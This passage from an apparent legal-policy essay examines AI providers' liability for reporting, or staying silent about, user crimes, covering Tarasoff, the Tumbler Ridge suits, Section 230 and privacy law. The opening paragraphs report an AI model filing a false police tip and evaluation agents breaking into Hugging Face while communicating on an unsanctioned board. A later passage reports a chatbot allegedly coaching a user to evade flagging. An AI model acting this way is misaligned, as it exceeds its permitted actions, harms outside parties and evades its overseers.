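In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, with no customer involved. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

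The incident was far too small to fall under SB 53, and the EU rules would probably not have covered it either. But Anthropic lacked the usual reasons for a provider to say little, because there was no customer's privacy to protect and no suspect who might destroy evidence. Its own reputation was at stake, and it held the records that would show what had gone wrong.

Because of that conflict of interest, the rule should be stricter than the one for customers' crimes. Once a provider confirms that its own model has acted on somebody else's system, it should tell the owner at once, even if the harm looks trivial, and give them the relevant logs. It can't justify a delay by saying that it is still identifying the culprit. It also shouldn't be the only judge of the damage. The police, for example, know better than Anthropic how much time a false murder tip can waste.

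Serious cases also need an outside investigator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reported two facts that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs: about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

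## What a provider risks by acting or failing to act

Victims can sue a provider for staying silent about an offender, and users can sue it for reading, sharing or closing their accounts without good reason. Most of the suits over silence so far concern violence and draw on a rule that American courts developed for therapists.

### The Tarasoff rule

To win a negligence suit, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it and caused their injury. American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, so a man who overhears his neighbours planning a robbery can legally stay silent.

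*Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, is the best-known exception. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his therapist that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted campus police, who detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 US states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and another 17 permit it.

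The duty depends on a special relationship with the dangerous person, knowledge of the danger, an identifiable victim and some way to act. All four are at issue in the Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That is a good answer to a claim under the state's statute on therapists, but courts can recognise special relationships that no statute mentions. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court found that a website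 owed no duty to a user who died from drugs he bought from someone he met there.

A chatbot company knows more about its users than that website did, because its product talks to each of them, sometimes for months. A court might find that the company has a special relationship with a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every day, but not with an office that uses it to format invoices.

The plaintiffs have a stronger case on knowledge. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Lior considers the case relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then read them. A flag that nobody reads is weaker evidence of knowledge. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it, before the son took his own life.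 If no employee read those flags, the father would have to show that someone at Google should have read them.

It is harder to show that OpenAI could have identified the victims. The chats that led to the June 2025 ban reportedly concerned a shopping mall, and the attack took place eight months later in a home and a school. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and did so after the county released him. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened a particular child. But in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's highest court extended a therapist's duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had not named.

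A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe has an easier argument here. She says the company failed to warn anyone named in her stalker's chat logs, although it had once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

OpenAI could have acted before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, since US law permits emergency reports about threats to life. British Columbia's lawsuit claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). A jury might doubt this, because the police in *Tarasoff* detained Poddar and still released him.

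The families may not need *Tarasoff*, because someone who makes a danger worse generally owes ordinary care to the people it threatens, even without a special relationship. If ChatGPT did teach the attacker how to avoid being flagged again, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's product added to the danger. In a complaint quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Jane Doe similarly blames the design of GPT-4o for reinforcing delusions and harmful conduct towards "identifiable individuals".

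### The Tumbler Ridge suits so far

The families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 29 April 2026 (Sagan, *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier said the new suits came because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, and by November there were 41 suits.

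OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs.

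On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the suits. It denies that it had a duty to warn and argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. A federal judge rejected a similar argument at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory. Even if the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's words, that is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI's employees should have phoned the police.

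As of 5 December, the court had not announced a decision on dismissal. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the attacker's chats, except for material such as advice on making weapons. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor "a central issue". That suggests the case may depend as much on what the chatbot wrote as on what the reviewers decided.

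Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to keep court documents secret, and other companies can still make a better case that the Act covers chatbots. If other judges go further and hold that it does not, American providers will lose their best excuse for not reporting fraud to the police.

### Fraud on a stranger

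The defrauded firm in the invoice case would have trouble with nearly every part of the *Tarasoff* rule. Nobody at the provider knew about the fraud until the firm complained, and a fraudster who asks for invoices does not depend on the provider as a patient depends on a therapist.

California courts also rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses, unless the defendant had a special relationship with the person who lost the money. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove local residents away. The firm might sue in Europe instead, where the outcome would depend on the country. French law allows compensation for financial losses caused by negligence much more readily than German law.

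Suppose the provider investigates the firm's complaint and finds draft invoices for 12 other companies. It now knows which companies are in danger and can phone them. If it does nothing, a US court might still find that it had no duty to act, even though most people would call that careless. Courts have applied similar reasoning to banks. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a bank owed no duty of care to a stranger whom one of its customers had defrauded.

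### When a notice turns into complicity

The 12 companies might do better to accuse the provider of *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. The Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit over an Islamic State (ISIS) attack in Istanbul. The plaintiffs said Twitter and other platforms knew the group used their services and did too little to stop it. The justices unanimously required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" and were reluctant to punish companies for mere inaction. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that banks could fare worse because they know more about their customers than social media platforms do. The same may be true of AI providers that read suspicious chats.

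The U.S. Supreme Court went further in March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a copyright case. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, identifying connections that people had used to pirate music. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a looser standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

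A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so a provider would almost certainly win under the majority's test. But that test comes from copyright law, and state law usually governs fraud. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that a company aids a fraud if it actually knows about that specific fraud and gives substantial help.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Cox* shows why a specific notice matters. She would have kept the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent if a defendant knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. She thought Cox wasn't liable because the notices identified a connection that a whole household or university might share, so the company didn't know who was breaking the law.

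An AI provider can often know much more. Suppose it receives the forged invoice, matches it to an account, reads the plans to defraud 12 more companies and leaves the account open for another month, during which its model writes the next invoices. Under the California rule, those victims could argue that the provider knew about this particular fraud and kept helping. Before the provider received the forged invoice, they could argue only that some of its millions of users were bound to be criminals, the kind of claim that failed in *Taamneh*.

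A notice can be false, and a competitor could send one to get a rival's account closed, so the provider needs time to check each notice, but it has no good reason to leave one unread. The provider's investigators also have specific knowledge of the crime if they keep an account open to identify accomplices. If challenged, they can say they meant to stop the crime, but they will want a plan written at the time to prove it.

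### Section 230 and generated text

Platforms sued over their users' crimes usually invoke Section 230 of the Communications Act, a 1996 amendment that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. A service loses this protection for material it helped create. A chatbot composes its answers, so its provider looks much more like an author than a platform does.

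The case closest to the invoice fraud is *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers impersonated a Bank of America executive in Facebook and Instagram ads for a fake stock-trading group, and investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. The investors argued that Meta's generative AI tools helped write the ads. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage and let claims for negligence and aiding and abetting fraud proceed.

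On the same day, he reached the opposite result in a parallel case, *Suddeth*, in which investors complained about how Meta's algorithms promoted scam ads. He considered the algorithms neutral, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*.

The court still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' suit in June because federal securities law overrides such state claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Shopifreaks' *Meta beats two class actions blaming its scam ads* (2026) reports that another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. That defence would not help a provider in the invoice case, because an invoice is not a security.

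A provider could still argue that its model's wording was innocent and that the offender made the invoice fraudulent by adding his own bank details. This argument is more convincing for a blank template than for a letter urging staff to pay before anyone checks. The Supreme Court has not decided how Section 230 applies to generated text. Lower courts have become more reluctant to apply it to generative AI, at least early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

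Section 230 may also not protect a company from a claim that it failed to warn of a danger it knew about. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed such a claim to proceed against Internet Brands, which owned a modelling website and allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to rape.

### The price of saying too much

If the Stored Communications Act does cover chatbots, users can sue a provider that knowingly discloses their chats when no exception applies. The Act sets minimum damages of $1,000 per person, plus legal fees, though some courts first require proof of an actual loss. In the earlier example, a service with 100 million users has a classifier that flags 108,000 of them for fraud. If the provider sent all the flagged users' chats to the police, it could owe them at least $108 million, including $8 million to users who had committed fraud.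 An emergency report carries much less risk, because a provider that relies on the statute in good faith has a complete defence.

European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches of the GDPR. People can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. Regulators are unlikely to impose a large fine on a provider for reporting one confirmed forgery, but they might if it routinely sends the police unverified suspicions.

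A person mistakenly reported to the police may sue for defamation. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), a bank had called the police about a customer whose cheque it wrongly thought was counterfeit, and officers handcuffed her. California's Supreme Court ruled for the bank because state law completely protected people who reported suspected crimes from most such claims. Since 2021, that protection has not covered reports that the caller knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. An AI provider should be safe if an employee read the chat and checked the facts, but it would run more risk if it forwarded a classifier's score without any review.

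Wrongful bans usually cost the provider little. Terms of service tend to give it broad power to close accounts and limit the damages it must pay, and most individuals can't afford to sue. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his son's infected groin for a doctor. Google closed his account and reported him, and it refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him. He considered suing but decided it would cost too much. A business that loses access because spies stole its key may have a better contract and larger losses.

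Reading chats can also lead to a lawsuit, even if the provider reports no one. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about privacy. A provider can reduce this risk by clearly explaining who reads chats and why. It would be unfortunate if companies stopped human review instead, because reviewers are the main protection against false reports.

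An American provider risks large claims by staying silent about threatened violence and very little by reporting it carefully. For fraud, claims over silence are weak, but the statute sets damages for unlawful disclosure. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise reporting threats but not forged invoices.

### The incentive not to look

A provider that does not monitor its users never acquires the knowledge that these claims depend on. Lior cautions that a broad duty to warn could therefore lead companies to stop monitoring. She proposes a narrow duty that applies only when software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the chats. This protects privacy well, but a company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers.

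In the 1990s, online services risked greater liability if they screened what users posted. One court dismissed a defamation claim against CompuServe, which did not review users' posts, because the company resembled a bookshop. Another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it screened messages. Congress passed Section 230 largely to stop courts from penalising companies for screening. If the section does not cover generated text, AI providers may face the same penalty.

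Lior expects courts to reject *wilful blindness*, but a provider can often rebut the accusation easily. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required proof that a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A provider that deleted its logs after receiving the defrauded firm's complaint would probably meet that test. A provider that had signed a zero data retention contract with a bank years earlier would not, because it had a legitimate reason and no particular crime in mind.

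So far the large AI companies have kept monitoring, which also protects their reputations and keeps criminals from abusing their services. The temptation not to monitor is probably greater for a small company that can attract customers by promising never to look at their conversations.

### Comparing the remedies

An invented example shows how different rules would change a provider's incentive to monitor. Suppose two providers each have 100 customers a year who would each cause $1 million in losses if not stopped. One provider monitors its service and finds 80 of them. It stops 70 but lets the other ten continue through careless but honest mistakes, so victims lose $30 million. The other provider never looks, and victims lose $100 million.

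| Rule | Provider that monitors pays | Provider that never looks pays |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known offenders | $10 million | Nothing |
| The same, with a safe harbour for honest mistakes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duty of reasonable monitoring | $10 million | $80 million |
| Liability for breaking a published policy | $10 million if it promised careful handling | Nothing if it promised no monitoring |

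A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. It could cover good-faith reports and honest decisions not to report, but not reckless ones. This would remove the penalty for looking for evidence of crime, but wouldn't give companies a reason to look. For fraud, Congress would also have to permit the disclosure itself.

Copyright law has a safe harbour for internet companies that cut off repeat infringers. Sotomayor objected that the decision in *Cox* made this safe harbour obsolete, since a company that faces no liability doesn't need protection and can stop responding to notices. Lawmakers who want AI providers to earn a safe harbour by monitoring would therefore have to ensure that those that don't monitor face some liability.

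A duty of reasonable monitoring does that directly, and it is the only rule in the table under which a provider risks more by not knowing than by knowing. It is also the most intrusive, because providers worried about lawsuits would read more innocent people's chats. If a statute effectively forced them to search for evidence of crime, courts might exclude what they found. A narrower duty to read and investigate credible complaints would avoid most of these problems. It would have helped the 12 companies in the invoice case, though not the first firm.

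Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes another approach, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems. Design defect claims do not depend on whether anyone read a particular chat, so a company would gain less by not reading them. But a model that writes a normal invoice on request is hardly defective, even if a scammer uses it, so the bill would probably do little for most fraud victims.

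Holding companies liable for breaking their published policies would require less new law. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices, and a company that undertakes to protect people can sometimes owe them a duty to do so carefully. This approach leaves companies free to choose their own methods, but it also gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. OpenAI's firmer wording on reporting threats is better for the public than its old "may", but future plaintiffs could more easily cite it against the company.
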